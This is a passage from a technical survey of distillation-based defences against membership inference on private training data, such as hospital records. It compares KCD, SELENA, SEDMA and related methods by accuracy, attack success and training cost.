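The defender can limit memorisation by training the generator with differential privacy, which usually means capping each record's effect on every parameter update and adding random noise. The privacy guarantee then covers everything the generator outputs, however many records the defender draws, and it would still hold if the hospital published the generator.

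But this doesn't give the student a privacy guarantee, because an ordinary teacher trained on the private records still labels the generated data, and its soft labels can reveal members as before. To extend the guarantee to the student, the defender has to make the labels private too. One way is to have the generator produce each record with its class and train the student on those classes, without a teacher.

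Another option is to label the generated records with PATE's noisy vote. This would also fill a gap in PATE, whose guarantee does not protect the people in its reference dataset. But each patient's record would then influence both the generator and the vote, so their privacy losses add up. If each has an ε of 2, the total is 4. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that raises an attack's highest possible true-positive rate from about 0.7% to about 5.5%, ignoring the small allowance δ.

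Limiting the influence of any one record makes the generated data less realistic. The generator has more trouble learning combinations that appear in only one or two patients, so the data is likely to get worse for rare cases first. The DCGAN experiments show that a student can lose seven or eight points of accuracy even when the generator has no such limit, and it would probably lose more with a private generator of the same kind.

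### Borrowing from a pretrained model

A defender may also start from a model that someone else has trained on public data. In *C2DP*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) propose a distillation defence conditioned on CLIP, a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images from the web. CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, and a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. In *TIER*, Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) describe C2DP as using CLIP to improve accuracy while relying less on private training data. They also object that distillation defences do not directly address a newer kind of attack, which uses the explanations some services return with each prediction.

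A student that draws on CLIP still relies largely on public data, because CLIP was trained on web images. The student benefits from those images just as DMP's student benefits from reference records. This is a large advantage on CIFAR10, because the web has many images of cats and trucks, but CLIP's training provides no comparable help with the yes/no codes in Texas100. A diffusion model that a hospital fine-tunes from a public one also relies on public data. A DCGAN trained from scratch needs no outside data, and neither does data-free distillation.

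With a pretrained model, the hospital does not have to find or store any public records itself. The model also leaks no additional information about the hospital's patients, provided their records were not in its training data. This condition is harder to check than it would be for a reference dataset, which the hospital can search for duplicates.

People whose data was used to train the pretrained model have a privacy interest too. Webster and Furon (2025) report in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* that earlier attacks on CLIP could reliably infer whether a person's name and picture were in its training data. They aim to recover people's names from pictures alone. *LeakyCLIP* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs training images from their captions.

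Some of the reported risk may be exaggerated. Gomez, in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, points out that almost all evaluations with near-perfect results took members from one collection of images and non-members from another. An attack can then succeed just by recognising which collection an image came from. This criticism applies to tests of whether an image was in the training data, so it does not by itself refute an attack that reconstructs images or recovers names.

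## Cross-distillation on the private data alone

A hospital without a reference dataset has only its private records as a source of realistic data. It could train a teacher on them, use the teacher to label the same records, and train a student on those labels. Developers often use this procedure, called self-distillation, to make a model more accurate, but it does little to prevent membership inference because the teacher was trained on the records it labels.

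### Why a teacher should not label its own training records

A teacher's soft labels for its own training records are usually nearly one-hot, with almost all the probability on one class. A student trained on them learns almost the same thing as it would from ordinary labels, and overfits as the teacher did.

For a soft label, the slope of the student's loss with respect to the correct class's logit is

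student's probability for the class − label's probability for the class

An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1. In the LiRA example, models trained on the rare patient's record gave it a confidence of about 95%, while models not trained on it gave it 27%. If the student starts at 27%, the slope is −0.73 with the ordinary label and −0.68 with a soft label from a teacher trained on the record. The soft label stops raising the student's confidence at 95% instead of 100%, but 95% is already strong evidence of membership.

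Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. A student that exactly matches the teacher's softened label has the same differences between its logits as the teacher, so at a temperature of 1 it is just as confident.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested self-distillation on CIFAR10 with the LiRA attack. For every shadow model, they trained a teacher and then a student on the same images. They varied how much the student relied on the teacher's soft labels rather than the true ones. The attack was slightly more successful when the student relied more on the teacher, probably because the second round of training reinforced what the teacher had memorised.

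### Labelling each record with a different teacher

The remedy is to label each record with a teacher that did not train on it. The soft label is then a model's prediction for a non-member, and the student learns to match it. For the rare patient, the label assigns the correct class a probability of 27%, so the slope of the loss is zero once the student also reaches 27%.

Zheng, Cao and Wang (2021) proposed two versions of this idea in *Resisting membership inference attacks through knowledge distillation*. In complementary knowledge distillation (CKD), the student trains only on private records. Each record's soft label comes from a teacher trained on the complementary set, which is all the private data except the group containing that record.

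Pseudo-complementary knowledge distillation (PCKD) gives each teacher a smaller training set and averages the outputs of several teachers to produce the soft labels. With five groups of records, for example, a defender could train one teacher on each group and label each record with the average output of the four teachers that were not trained on it. Smaller training sets make the teachers less accurate, so PCKD pre-trains them. If the pre-training uses outside data, PCKD depends on that data, as a defence built on CLIP does.

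Zheng and colleagues report that both methods lowered attack accuracy by nearly 25% on average, with a negligible loss of model accuracy. PCKD took nearly 40% less training time than CKD. They also report a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than DMP achieves.

Chourasia and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and NEC published knowledge cross-distillation (KCD) later in 2021. Like CKD, KCD labels each record with one teacher, without the averaging used in PCKD. Its loss also has an adjustable weight that lets the student learn partly from the true labels.

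### How KCD works

1. The defender divides the private records into *n* parts that do not overlap.
2. For each part, the defender trains a teacher on all the other parts.
3. Each teacher computes soft labels for the one part that it did not train on.
4. The defender combines the labelled parts and trains one student on all of them.
5. The defender releases the student and keeps the teachers and soft labels secret, or deletes them.

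Suppose a hospital splits 10,000 records into *n* = 5 parts of 2,000. The first teacher trains on the 8,000 records in parts two to five and labels the 2,000 in part one. The second trains on parts one, three, four and five and labels part two, and so on. Every record receives one soft label, and the student trains on all 10,000 records.

To use DMP, the same hospital would have to set some records aside. An even split would leave 5,000 for the teacher and 5,000 for the student.

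Statisticians use the same arrangement in cross-validation, where they test a method on each part of a dataset after fitting it to the others. The hospital can therefore use the teachers' accuracy on the parts they did not train on to estimate roughly how well an undefended model would do on new patients, without training another model.

The student's loss on each record is

α × (loss against the soft label) + (1 − α) × (loss against the true label)

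where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the student learns only from the teachers, and at α = 0 it is an ordinary undefended model. If both losses are cross-entropy at a temperature of 1, this is equivalent to training on a single label that blends the two. The rare patient's blended label gives the correct class this probability:

| α | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 34% |
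| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0 | 100% |

Lowering α corrects the teachers' mistakes, which should make the student more accurate, but it also raises the student's confidence on members above what a non-member would get. Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite effect on privacy in self-distillation, where a larger α slightly helped the attacker. A larger α favours privacy only if the soft labels come from teachers that did not train on the records they label.

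### What it costs to train

In the example, cross-distillation processes five times as many records as ordinary training if every model trains for the same number of epochs (passes through its training data). Each of the five teachers processes 8,000 records per epoch, or 40,000 in total, and the student processes another 10,000. The total is 50,000, compared with 10,000 for ordinary training.

In general, *n* teachers each train on (*n* − 1)/*n* of the data, so training them all takes as much compute as *n* − 1 ordinary runs. Training the student adds one more run, for a total of *n*. The soft labels add little, since they need only one prediction per record. The hospital can train the teachers at the same time if it has enough hardware, and the released student takes no more compute to run than an undefended model.

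The audit takes more computing, because every shadow model must go through the whole procedure, including a new random division into parts. With *n* = 10, an audit with 256 shadow models takes as much computing as 2,560 ordinary runs. At the speed that Du and colleagues reported for ordinary models, this would take about 30 hours on Purchase100 or Texas100 and about two months on CIFAR10.

### Results on tables and images

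Chourasia and colleagues compared KCD with DMP and an undefended model. The attack accuracies in the table are for score-based attacks, which use the confidence vector.

| Dataset and model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, undefended | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Purchase100, DMP | 75.4% | 57.1% |
| Purchase100, KCD | 75.7% | 58.8% |
| Texas100, undefended | 52.5% | 69.9% |
| Texas100, DMP | 51.9% | 56.3% |
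| Texas100, KCD | 52.0% | 56.2% |

KCD was about as accurate as DMP on both tabular datasets, and it did not need a separate reference dataset. On Texas100, the two methods also gave almost identical protection. On Purchase100, KCD leaked slightly more, with an attacker's advantage of 17.6% against 14.2% for DMP, but both figures are far below the undefended model's 47.4%.

The CIFAR10 results are less favourable to KCD. KCD and DMP both reached a test accuracy of 82.2%, but attack accuracy was 55.8% for KCD and 51.1% for DMP. The attacker's advantage was therefore 11.6% against KCD, about five times the 2.2% against DMP. A defender with suitable reference images has good reason to prefer DMP for protecting an image classifier.

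One likely cause is that KCD's student trains on the private images, while DMP's student never does. A large image network can learn each training image's soft label almost exactly, and this close fit may itself distinguish members from non-members.

Chourasia and colleagues claim that KCD has a much better trade-off between accuracy and privacy on CIFAR10 than earlier defences that also need no public data. KCD was 6.7 points more accurate than DMP trained on generated images, but it also leaked more. Score-based attacks reached 55.8% on KCD, while the white-box attack on the DMP student reached only 52.6%. A defender who cares most about privacy could therefore reasonably choose DMP with generated images.

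### A less favourable test by another team

*SEDMA* (Nakai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested KCD with ten parts and α = 1. The table gives the results, including those for the most successful attack that uses one query per record.

| Dataset | Undefended: test accuracy | KCD: accuracy on private records | KCD: test accuracy | Undefended: attack | KCD: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 84.2% | 82.1% | 74.8% | 69.0% | 64.3% |
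| Texas100 | 52.3% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR100 | 77.7% | 76.1% | 69.8% | 85.0% | 61.3% |

KCD lowered test accuracy by 9.4 points on Purchase100 and 5.0 on Texas100, whereas Chourasia and colleagues had reported losses of 1.3 and 0.5. It also protected Purchase100 much less than they had reported, lowering attack accuracy by under five points instead of 15.

Several differences could explain this. Nakai and colleagues used α = 1, which discards the true labels, and their undefended Purchase100 model was seven points more accurate to begin with. They also did not remove high-entropy records, an adjustment they attribute to the KCD paper. They were comparing KCD with a defence of their own, so they had less reason to tune KCD carefully. Even so, KCD may reduce the accuracy of a hospital's model by more than a point.

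The results also show that the student still reveals members, because it is more accurate on them than on new records. On all three datasets, its accuracy on the private records was within about two points of the undefended model's test accuracy, as KCD should produce, because the student reproduces labels from teachers that had not trained on those records. But the student was five to seven points less accurate on new records, probably because it had also learned the teachers' mistakes.

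This gap would give the gap attack an accuracy of only 52% to 54%, so the best attacks must have relied mainly on other differences between members and non-members. On Texas100, the best single-query attack identified 24.5% of the members, and 81.6% of the records it labelled as members were members. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%.

Against the undefended Texas100 model, the best attack found 65.6% of members with a precision of 76.4%. KCD greatly reduced the number of people identified, but when half the tested records were members, those flagged as members still usually were. Nakai and colleagues used only 15 shadow models for LiRA, when the usual minimum is 64, so a full attack might identify more people.

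### Averaging models to save computing time

Nakai and colleagues propose SEDMA, a defence meant to require less training computation than KCD. It trains one small model on each part of the data, then combines models by averaging their parameters. This averaging comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records.

In the main experiments, SEDMA divides the data into seven parts and averages the models in groups of three. For any given part, 20 of the 35 possible groups exclude it and can therefore label it. Training the seven small models takes about as much compute in total as one ordinary training run, and training the student takes about as much again. The averaged models may also need further training, which must leave out the records they will label, or the method loses its protection.

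SEDMA had higher test accuracy than KCD and lower attack accuracy on all three datasets:

| Dataset | KCD: test | SEDMA: test | KCD: attack | SEDMA: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 74.8% | 79.6% | 64.3% | 58.4% |
| Texas100 | 47.4% | 53.9% | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 69.8% | 74.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |

These results are promising, but they come from the paper that introduced SEDMA. The paper's text also states that no attack on SEDMA exceeded 53%, which contradicts the higher figures above from its detailed results.

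### Splitting, reusing and the number of parts

KCD splits the private data so that no teacher labels its own training records, and reuses the data so that every record helps train both the student and most of the teachers. Chourasia and colleagues tested each idea separately, and neither gave as good a trade-off as the two together.

With splitting alone, the defender uses some of the private records to train a teacher and the rest as a reference dataset. This is DMP with less data for each model, and both models lose accuracy. With reusing alone, one teacher trains on all the records and then labels those same records. This is ordinary self-distillation, which keeps the accuracy but leaks membership. The paper's text gives the dataset for this experiment as CIFAR10, but the graph's caption gives it as Purchase100, so it is unclear which dataset the result describes.

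They also varied the number of parts from 2 to 15 on CIFAR10. As Nakai and colleagues summarise the results, more parts generally improved both privacy and accuracy, but there was little further gain beyond about ten. The sizes of the teachers' training sets help to explain this. For a hospital with 10,000 records, they would be:

| Parts | Records per teacher | Cost in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
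| 2 | 5,000 | 2 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 10 |
| 15 | 9,333 | 15 |

Going from two parts to five gives each teacher 3,000 more records, while going from ten to 15 adds only 333 and takes 50% more computing. More accurate teachers also make fewer mistakes for the student to copy, which may be why privacy improved along with accuracy.

A small hospital may benefit more from extra parts than these experiments suggest, because each record matters more when there are few. It can check this without much computation by training a few teachers with different values of *n* and comparing their accuracy on the records left out of their training, before it trains any students.

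### Duplicate records

KCD protects a record only if the teacher that labels it has learned nothing specific about it. Duplicates break this condition. Suppose the rare patient's record is in part one and an identical copy is in part three. The first teacher leaves out part one but trains on part three, so it has memorised the copy and gives the record in part one a confidence of about 95% instead of 27%. The third teacher, which trained on part one, makes the same error with the copy. Both soft labels then resemble those from self-distillation, and the student learns to be unusually confident about this patient.

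If the data is divided at random into *n* equal parts, the chance that two copies end up in different parts is about 1 − 1/*n*. It is 50% with two parts, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Raising *n* makes the teachers more accurate but leaves more duplicates unprotected.

Near-duplicates, such as two similar stays by one patient, cause the same problem to a lesser degree, as they do in DMP. They are also harder to find, since the defender has to decide how similar two records must be to count.

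Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates in a related setting, with one teacher and a separate set of images for the student. They used software to find and remove 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR10's 50,000 training images. They then put the duplicates back and tried to identify the teacher's training images from its soft labels for the student's images. The attack was significantly more successful on images that had a duplicate in the student's set. Some leakage remained even without duplicates, so removing them only reduces the risk.

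They did not attack KCD or CKD, and left attacks on defences with several teachers to later work. But their finding applies directly to the step in which a KCD teacher labels records it did not train on. Duplicates may also have contributed to KCD's weaker protection on CIFAR10, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DMP's private and reference images came from the same benchmark and could have contained duplicates of each other.

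A defender can delete exact copies that serve no purpose. It should keep each set of remaining duplicates and near-duplicates in one part, and do the same with each patient's records, so that the teacher labelling them has trained on none of them. For yes/no data such as Texas100, the defender can group records that differ on fewer features than some limit. It should repeat the audit with a stricter and a looser limit, because no single limit is obviously right.

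### Outliers and rare classes

Chourasia and colleagues list duplicates, near-duplicates, outliers and minority classes among the cases they did not test. Outliers and minority classes matter a great deal in a hospital.

An outlier's soft label is likely to be wrong, because the teacher trained on no similar records. The rare patient's label gives 73% of the probability to incorrect procedures. At α = 1, the student learns this mistake and may predict the wrong procedure for similar patients in the future. A lower α would correct the mistake, but the student would then be more confident about this patient than a model that had never trained on the record. The defender can't avoid this conflict by changing *n*, because splitting the data into a different number of parts doesn't add similar patients.

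The average figures for KCD do not show whether it protects such people. In principle their labels change most, from 95% to 27% in this example, so KCD could help them more than anyone else. But the student might still learn the unusual label itself, and an attacker with shadow models could look for that.

Classes with very few records are another difficulty. If a procedure appears only three times in the hospital's data, a random division into two parts puts all three records in the same part a quarter of the time. The teacher that labels them then has no examples of the procedure in its training data and gives it a probability close to zero. With α = 1, the student learns to predict some other procedure for these patients. With ten parts, the chance that all three records fall in the same part drops to about 1%.

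The defender can spread each class evenly across the parts instead of leaving it to chance, while still keeping duplicates together. This does not help if a procedure appears only once, because the teacher that labels that record was trained on no examples of the procedure. The hospital could use the true label for that record, which would teach the student the procedure but expose the patient. It could also merge the procedure with a related one or leave it out of the model's task.

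## SELENA: distilling from an ensemble of overlapping models

KCD labels each private record with a single teacher, so the student also learns that teacher's mistakes. SELENA ("self ensemble architecture"), a defence by Tang and colleagues, labels each record with the average prediction of several models, none of which trained on it. Like KCD, it needs no data beyond the private records.

SELENA starts with an ensemble called Split-AI, where "AI" stands for "adaptive inference". This ensemble could answer users' queries itself, and Tang and colleagues prove that it would resist one common kind of attack, but other attacks defeat it easily. The defender therefore uses it only to label the training data for a student model, and then releases the student.

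### How Split-AI works

1. The defender chooses a number of sub-models, *K*. For each private record, the defender draws *L* of them at random and lists their numbers.
2. Each sub-model trains on all the records except those that list its number, which is about (*K* − *L*)/*K* of the data.
3. When a query arrives, the ensemble checks whether it exactly matches a private record. If it does, the ensemble returns the average confidence vector of the *L* sub-models listed for that record.
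4. If nothing matches, the ensemble picks a private record at random and uses the *L* sub-models listed for that one.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with *K* = 5 and *L* = 2. Records A, B and C are members, and D is a non-member.

| Record | Sub-models that train on it | Sub-models that answer a query about it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
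| D | None | The pair listed for a random member, such as B's 2 and 3 |

None of the five sub-models trained on D, so all five could answer the query about it. But an average of five predictions tends to be smoother than an average of two, and an attacker could use that difference to recognise non-members.

The main experiments use *K* = 25 and *L* = 10. With those settings, a hospital with 10,000 records would train each sub-model on about 6,000 of them. With PATE, 25 teachers would have only 400 records each.

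The choice of sub-models matters greatly. Tang and colleagues compared Split-AI with an ordinary ensemble that averages the outputs of all 25 sub-models for every query. The attacks in the table use one query per record.

| Dataset | Split-AI: members | Split-AI: test | Split-AI: attack | All 25: members | All 25: test | All 25: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 82.6% | 83.0% | 50.3% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 62.0% |
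| Texas100 | 56.1% | 55.9% | 50.7% | 81.9% | 56.6% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR100 | 77.9% | 77.7% | 50.8% | 99.98% | 78.1% | 69.2% |

Averaging all 25 sub-models gives little protection, because most of them were trained on any given member. Split-AI leaves those sub-models out of the average and loses less than one percentage point of test accuracy.

### Why a single direct query reveals nothing

Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only Split-AI's answer to one query about the exact record can do no better than random guessing. In their version of the membership game, the attacker supplies 2*n* records and the defender trains the ensemble on a random *n* of them. The defender then picks one of the 2*n* at random and shows the attacker that record and the ensemble's answer. The attacker correctly guesses whether the record was used in training exactly 50% of the time.

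If the record is a member, the answer comes from *L* sub-models that left it out, so they trained only on the other *n* − 1 members. If the record is a non-member, the ensemble uses a member's list instead. The answer then comes from *L* sub-models that left out that member, so they too trained only on *n* − 1 members. In both cases, those *n* − 1 members are a random selection from the 2*n* − 1 records other than the one in question. The answer therefore follows the same probability distribution whether or not the record is a member.

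The proof does not depend on how much the sub-models overfit. It also holds if the attacker chooses which record to target, so it covers patients with unusual records as well as typical ones.

### Repeated and slightly altered queries

The guarantee fails if the attacker sends the same query twice. A member always gets the same answer because its list is fixed. A non-member gets a newly drawn list each time, from about 3.3 million possible lists when *K* = 25 and *L* = 10. If the two answers differ, the record must be a non-member, and if they are identical, it is almost certainly a member.

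The defender could stop this by always using the same list for the same input, but an attacker can also change the record slightly. The altered record no longer matches anything in the private data, so the ensemble picks ten sub-models as it would for a non-member. If the original record is a member, about six of those ten trained on it.

The rare patient's record from the LiRA example gets a confidence of about 95% from models that trained on it and 27% from models that did not. A query with the exact record returns about 27% whether or not the patient is a member. Changing one irrelevant feature in the query leaves the result at about 27% for a non-member but raises it to about 68% for a member.

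Tang and colleagues tested this by flipping one yes/no feature or changing one pixel by the smallest possible step. Attack accuracy against Split-AI rose from about 50% to 60.8% on Purchase100, 64.1% on Texas100 and 66.0% on CIFAR100.

Split-AI is also awkward to run, because the service has to keep the private records available for the matching step and run ten models for each query. The hospital can't give the ensemble to someone else either, since the recipient would get all the sub-models and the private records.

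*MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2023) proposes another defence, which answers each query without the models trained on the queried record. Nakai and colleagues note that MIAShield also has to run several models per query and works only for images and similar data that the defender can augment with altered copies.

### Distilling the ensemble into one model

SELENA's second stage replaces the ensemble with a single student:

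1. The defender queries Split-AI once with each exact private record and saves the answer as that record's soft label.
2. The defender trains a new model, with the same architecture as the sub-models, on all the private records and their soft labels.
3. The defender releases this student and deletes the sub-models and soft labels.

Repeating a query to the student gains the attacker nothing, because the student always returns the same answer. Altering the query no longer helps either, since the student has no matching step to evade. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with altered records, attack accuracy against the student was 53.1% on Purchase100, 53.2% on Texas100 and 55.0% on CIFAR100, slightly lower in each case than with the exact records.

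Duplicates weaken the protection that soft labels give, as they do in KCD. If the rare patient's record appears twice, each copy gets its own random list, so about six of the ten sub-models that label one copy have trained on the other. The soft label then gives the correct class about 68% instead of 27%. KCD with ten parts has a 90% chance of giving the correct class about 95%. A defender can avoid the problem by assigning the same list to all copies of a record, and to all of one patient's hospital stays.

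### What remains of the guarantee

The theorem covers Split-AI, but the attacker queries the student. To extend the theorem to the student, Tang and colleagues assume that distillation is *stable*, meaning that the student's answers closely follow the ensemble's.

For each record, they compare the distribution of the ensemble's answers over many training runs with the distribution of the student's answers. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers. Distillation is (α, β)-stable if this distance is α or more for at most a share β of the records. The α here is unrelated to the weight in KCD's loss. For an attacker who makes one direct query, the bound is then

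probability of a correct guess ≤ 50% + α + β

If α were 0.02 and β were 0.03, for example, no such attack could exceed 55%.

This bound does not follow from the definition, which pools the training runs in which the record was a member with those in which it was not. The pooled distributions could match even if the student's answers depended on membership. The definition must require the student to match the ensemble in each case separately.

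Tang and colleagues call the assumption mild, but their results suggest that it holds much better for members than for non-members. On Purchase100, the ensemble was 82.6% accurate on members and the student 82.7%. On test records, the ensemble was 83.0% accurate and the student only 79.3%. The student was trained on the ensemble's soft labels for members but had to generalise to other records. On the other two datasets, the student was also more than three points less accurate than the ensemble on test records.

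The student's bound is also only an average over records, whereas Split-AI's theorem holds for any record the attacker chooses. If β is 0.01, the bound allows the student to expose 1% of patients completely, and these could be the hospital's rarest cases.

### Similar records with different labels

Even with stability, the bound covers only one direct query. Tang and colleagues give an example in which several queries could reveal members. Two records are almost identical, but one is labelled 0 and the other 1. If only one is in the training data, Tang and colleagues expect the model to give that record's label to both, so an attacker who queries both would learn which one was the member.

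This reasoning applies better to Split-AI than to the student. If only one of the records is a member, its soft label comes from sub-models that trained on neither, so the student gets no information about whether its original label was 0 or 1. The student is more likely to leak when both records are members. Most of the sub-models that label each record then have trained on the other, so each soft label leans towards the wrong class. If the student memorises these swapped labels, an attacker who sees them could infer that both records were in the training data.

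Tang and colleagues measured the risk on CIFAR100, using Split-AI rather than the student. They paired each training image with the closest test image from a different class. They then tested whether attacks could distinguish the ensemble's answers for the test image when they came from the sub-models assigned to the training image from its answers when they came from random sub-models. The attacks did little better than guessing unless the two images were very close, and only six of the 50,000 training images had a partner within the smallest distance tested.

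Tang and colleagues conclude that such pairs are too rare to matter in real data. This is reasonable for photographs, but they did not repeat the test on the hospital records in Texas100, which may be different. Two patients can easily have the same diagnoses and similar ages but undergo different procedures.

### Cross-distillation as the case *L* = 1

If each record is left out of exactly one sub-model's training set, only that sub-model labels it. This is essentially KCD with *K* parts and only soft labels, except that Split-AI assigns each record independently, so its parts are not exactly equal in size.

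The other cross-distillation method, PCKD, fits the same scheme. With five groups and one teacher per group, *K* = 5 and *L* = 4.

A larger *L* averages more predictions for each label but leaves each sub-model with less training data. Tang and colleagues varied *L* on Purchase100 with *K* fixed at 25. The attacks use one direct query.

| *L* | Share of data per sub-model | Sub-model: test | Split-AI: test | Student: test | Attack on student |
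|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 55.7% |
| 7 | 72% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 79.9% | 54.6% |
| 10 | 60% | 77.9% | 83.0% | 79.3% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 40% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 51.6% |

Raising *L* from 5 to 10 lowers the student's accuracy by half a percentage point and the attacker's advantage by more than two-fifths. Tang and colleagues suggest that the student can imitate the ensemble more easily when *L* is larger. One possible reason is that averaging cancels out the quirks of individual sub-models, which leaves the student fewer record-specific details to memorise.

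They give no figures for *L* = 1, but say that the ensemble is then less accurate than one model trained on all the data. Nakai and colleagues compared KCD with ten parts to SELENA with 25 sub-models. SELENA was four to six points more accurate on all three datasets, and the best attack on it was less successful. On Purchase100, the best attack reached 59.3% on SELENA and 64.3% on KCD. The two defences differ in more than *L*, so averaging may not explain the whole improvement.

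Adding sub-models beyond 25 brings little benefit. With *L* kept at two-fifths of *K*, the Purchase100 student had a test accuracy of 77.7% with five sub-models, 79.3% with 25 and 79.2% with 50. Attack accuracy was 55.3%, 53.3% and 53.2%, respectively.

### Results with 25 sub-models

Tang and colleagues gave the attacker half of the members and half of the non-members as prior knowledge and tested attacks on the rest. The "best attack" is the most accurate of those they tried, including attacks designed specifically for SELENA.

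| Dataset | Undefended: test | SELENA: test | Undefended: best attack | SELENA: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 | 52.3% | 52.6% | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 58.3% |

SELENA reduced the attacker's advantage by a factor of three to four. It lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on Purchase100 and 2.4 on CIFAR100, but did not lower it on Texas100. There, the ensemble was 3.6 points more accurate than the undefended model, which made up for the accuracy the student lost in distillation.

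The results did not depend much on the architecture. Tang and colleagues tried networks of different depths and widths, and adjusted *K* and *L* for each. The best attack never exceeded 56.2% on Purchase100 or 57.6% on Texas100. It reached 57.3% on CIFAR100 against VGG-16, a second image classifier.

A defender who needs more accuracy can mix the true label into each soft label, as in KCD. On Purchase100, giving the true label a weight of 10% raised test accuracy by about one point, and 20% raised it by about two. The best attack stayed at or below 56% in both cases. The defender can therefore recover half of the lost accuracy with a fairly small increase in average leakage, although the true labels would most affect patients the sub-models misclassify.

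All these attacks are black-box, and Tang and colleagues leave white-box attacks to future work.

### An attack with a shadow ensemble

The student learned to reproduce the ensemble's soft labels for members, but it never saw soft labels for non-members. An attacker who could work out what soft label a record would have received could check how closely the student's answer matches it. This is the idea behind the adaptive attack that Tang and colleagues designed:

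1. The attacker takes the members they already know, which is half of the training data in the main experiments.
2. The attacker draws new random lists for these records and trains a shadow Split-AI on them. The defender's own lists are secret.
3. The attacker queries the shadow ensemble with the target record to estimate its soft label.
4. The attacker queries the student with the same record and compares the two confidence vectors.

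Tang and colleagues tried four ways to compare the two vectors. Two set a threshold on the distance between them, measured as either straight-line distance or cross-entropy. The other two trained a neural network, either on both vectors and the true label or on the vectors' difference.

| Dataset | Best ordinary single-query attack | Best label-only attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
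| Purchase100 | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 | 54.8% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR100 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 58.3% |

The shadow ensemble made a substantial difference only on CIFAR100, where it raised the attacker's advantage from 10.2% to 16.6%. Without it, the evaluation would have understated the leakage there by more than a third.

The attack works better when the attacker knows more of the members, because a shadow ensemble trained on only part of the data gives less confident soft labels than the defender's ensemble does. On CIFAR100, once the attacker knew at least 70% of the members, SELENA leaked slightly more than adversarial regularisation. An auditor at the hospital knows all the members, so they can build a stronger version of this attack than an outsider who knows only half.

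### The cost of training

SELENA trains *K* sub-models, each on (*K* − *L*)/*K* of the data, which takes as much computing as *K* − *L* ordinary runs. The student adds one more:

cost in ordinary runs = *K* − *L* + 1

With 25 sub-models and *L* = 10, the formula gives 16 runs. An ordinary run on CIFAR100 took Tang and colleagues 1.78 hours on one graphics processor, so 16 runs should take 28.5 hours. They measured 29.6 hours.

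The formula underestimates the time on the two tabular datasets. SELENA took 359 seconds on Purchase100, 38 times as long as an ordinary run, and 343 seconds on Texas100, 32 times as long. The student trained for twice as many epochs as an ordinary model on Purchase100 and 1.5 times as many on Texas100, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Fixed overhead such as loading data may matter more when an ordinary run lasts only about ten seconds.

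The sub-models do not depend on one another, so a defender with 25 processors can train them all at once. Tang and colleagues estimate that training on CIFAR100 would then take 3.0 hours.

Auditing SELENA with 256 shadow models takes as much computing as 4,096 ordinary runs. On one processor, at the speeds used for the KCD estimate, this would take about two days for Purchase100 or Texas100 and about three months for CIFAR10.

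### Averaging parameters with SEDMA

SEDMA, the defence by Nakai and colleagues, aims to reduce this overhead. It averages the parameters of three networks to make a single new network, whereas SELENA averages the confidence vectors of ten separate networks.

Averaging parameters is riskier than averaging predictions because two networks that work equally well may store the same feature in different places, and their average may then work badly. Federated learning limits this problem by repeatedly restarting every participant from a shared model. SEDMA averages sub-models after they have trained separately, which may be why the combined models sometimes need further training.

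The main setting is the share of the private data that each combined model has learned from. With three of seven parts, the share is 43%, compared with 60% for each of SELENA's sub-models and 90% for KCD's teachers with ten parts. Nakai and colleagues varied the share from 29% to 93% on Purchase100. Larger shares tended to raise both the student's accuracy and the attack's accuracy.

They also ran SELENA with Tang and colleagues' settings:

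| Dataset | SELENA: test | SEDMA: test | SELENA: best single-query attack | SEDMA: best single-query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 79.1% | 79.6% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| Texas100 | 53.4% | 53.9% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 74.4% | 74.3% | 59.3% | 57.9% |

SEDMA matched SELENA's accuracy and leaked slightly less. The difference in leakage on CIFAR100 is about the size of the standard error, so it may be due to chance. SEDMA also has no equivalent of Split-AI's theorem, and Nakai and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

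Attack R was five percentage points more accurate against SELENA's Purchase100 student than the best attack in Tang and colleagues' tests. It compares the target model's result on a record with the results of shadow models, much as LiRA does. The other six single-query attacks reached at most 53.9% accuracy, so SELENA would have looked much safer without Attack R in the evaluation.

Average accuracy again does not show how reliable some of the attacker's guesses are. On CIFAR100, the best single-query attack identified 24.6% of SELENA's members, and 80.5% of the records it flagged were members. Against SEDMA, it identified 23.0% of members with a precision of 76.1%.

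SEDMA's clearest advantage over SELENA is training time. Nakai and colleagues measured all the methods on one graphics processor:

| Method | Purchase100 | Texas100 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11 seconds | 14 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| KCD | 41 seconds | 43 seconds | 9.8 hours |
| SEDMA | 69 seconds | 72 seconds | 12.2 hours |
| SELENA | 433 seconds | 440 seconds | 30.4 hours |

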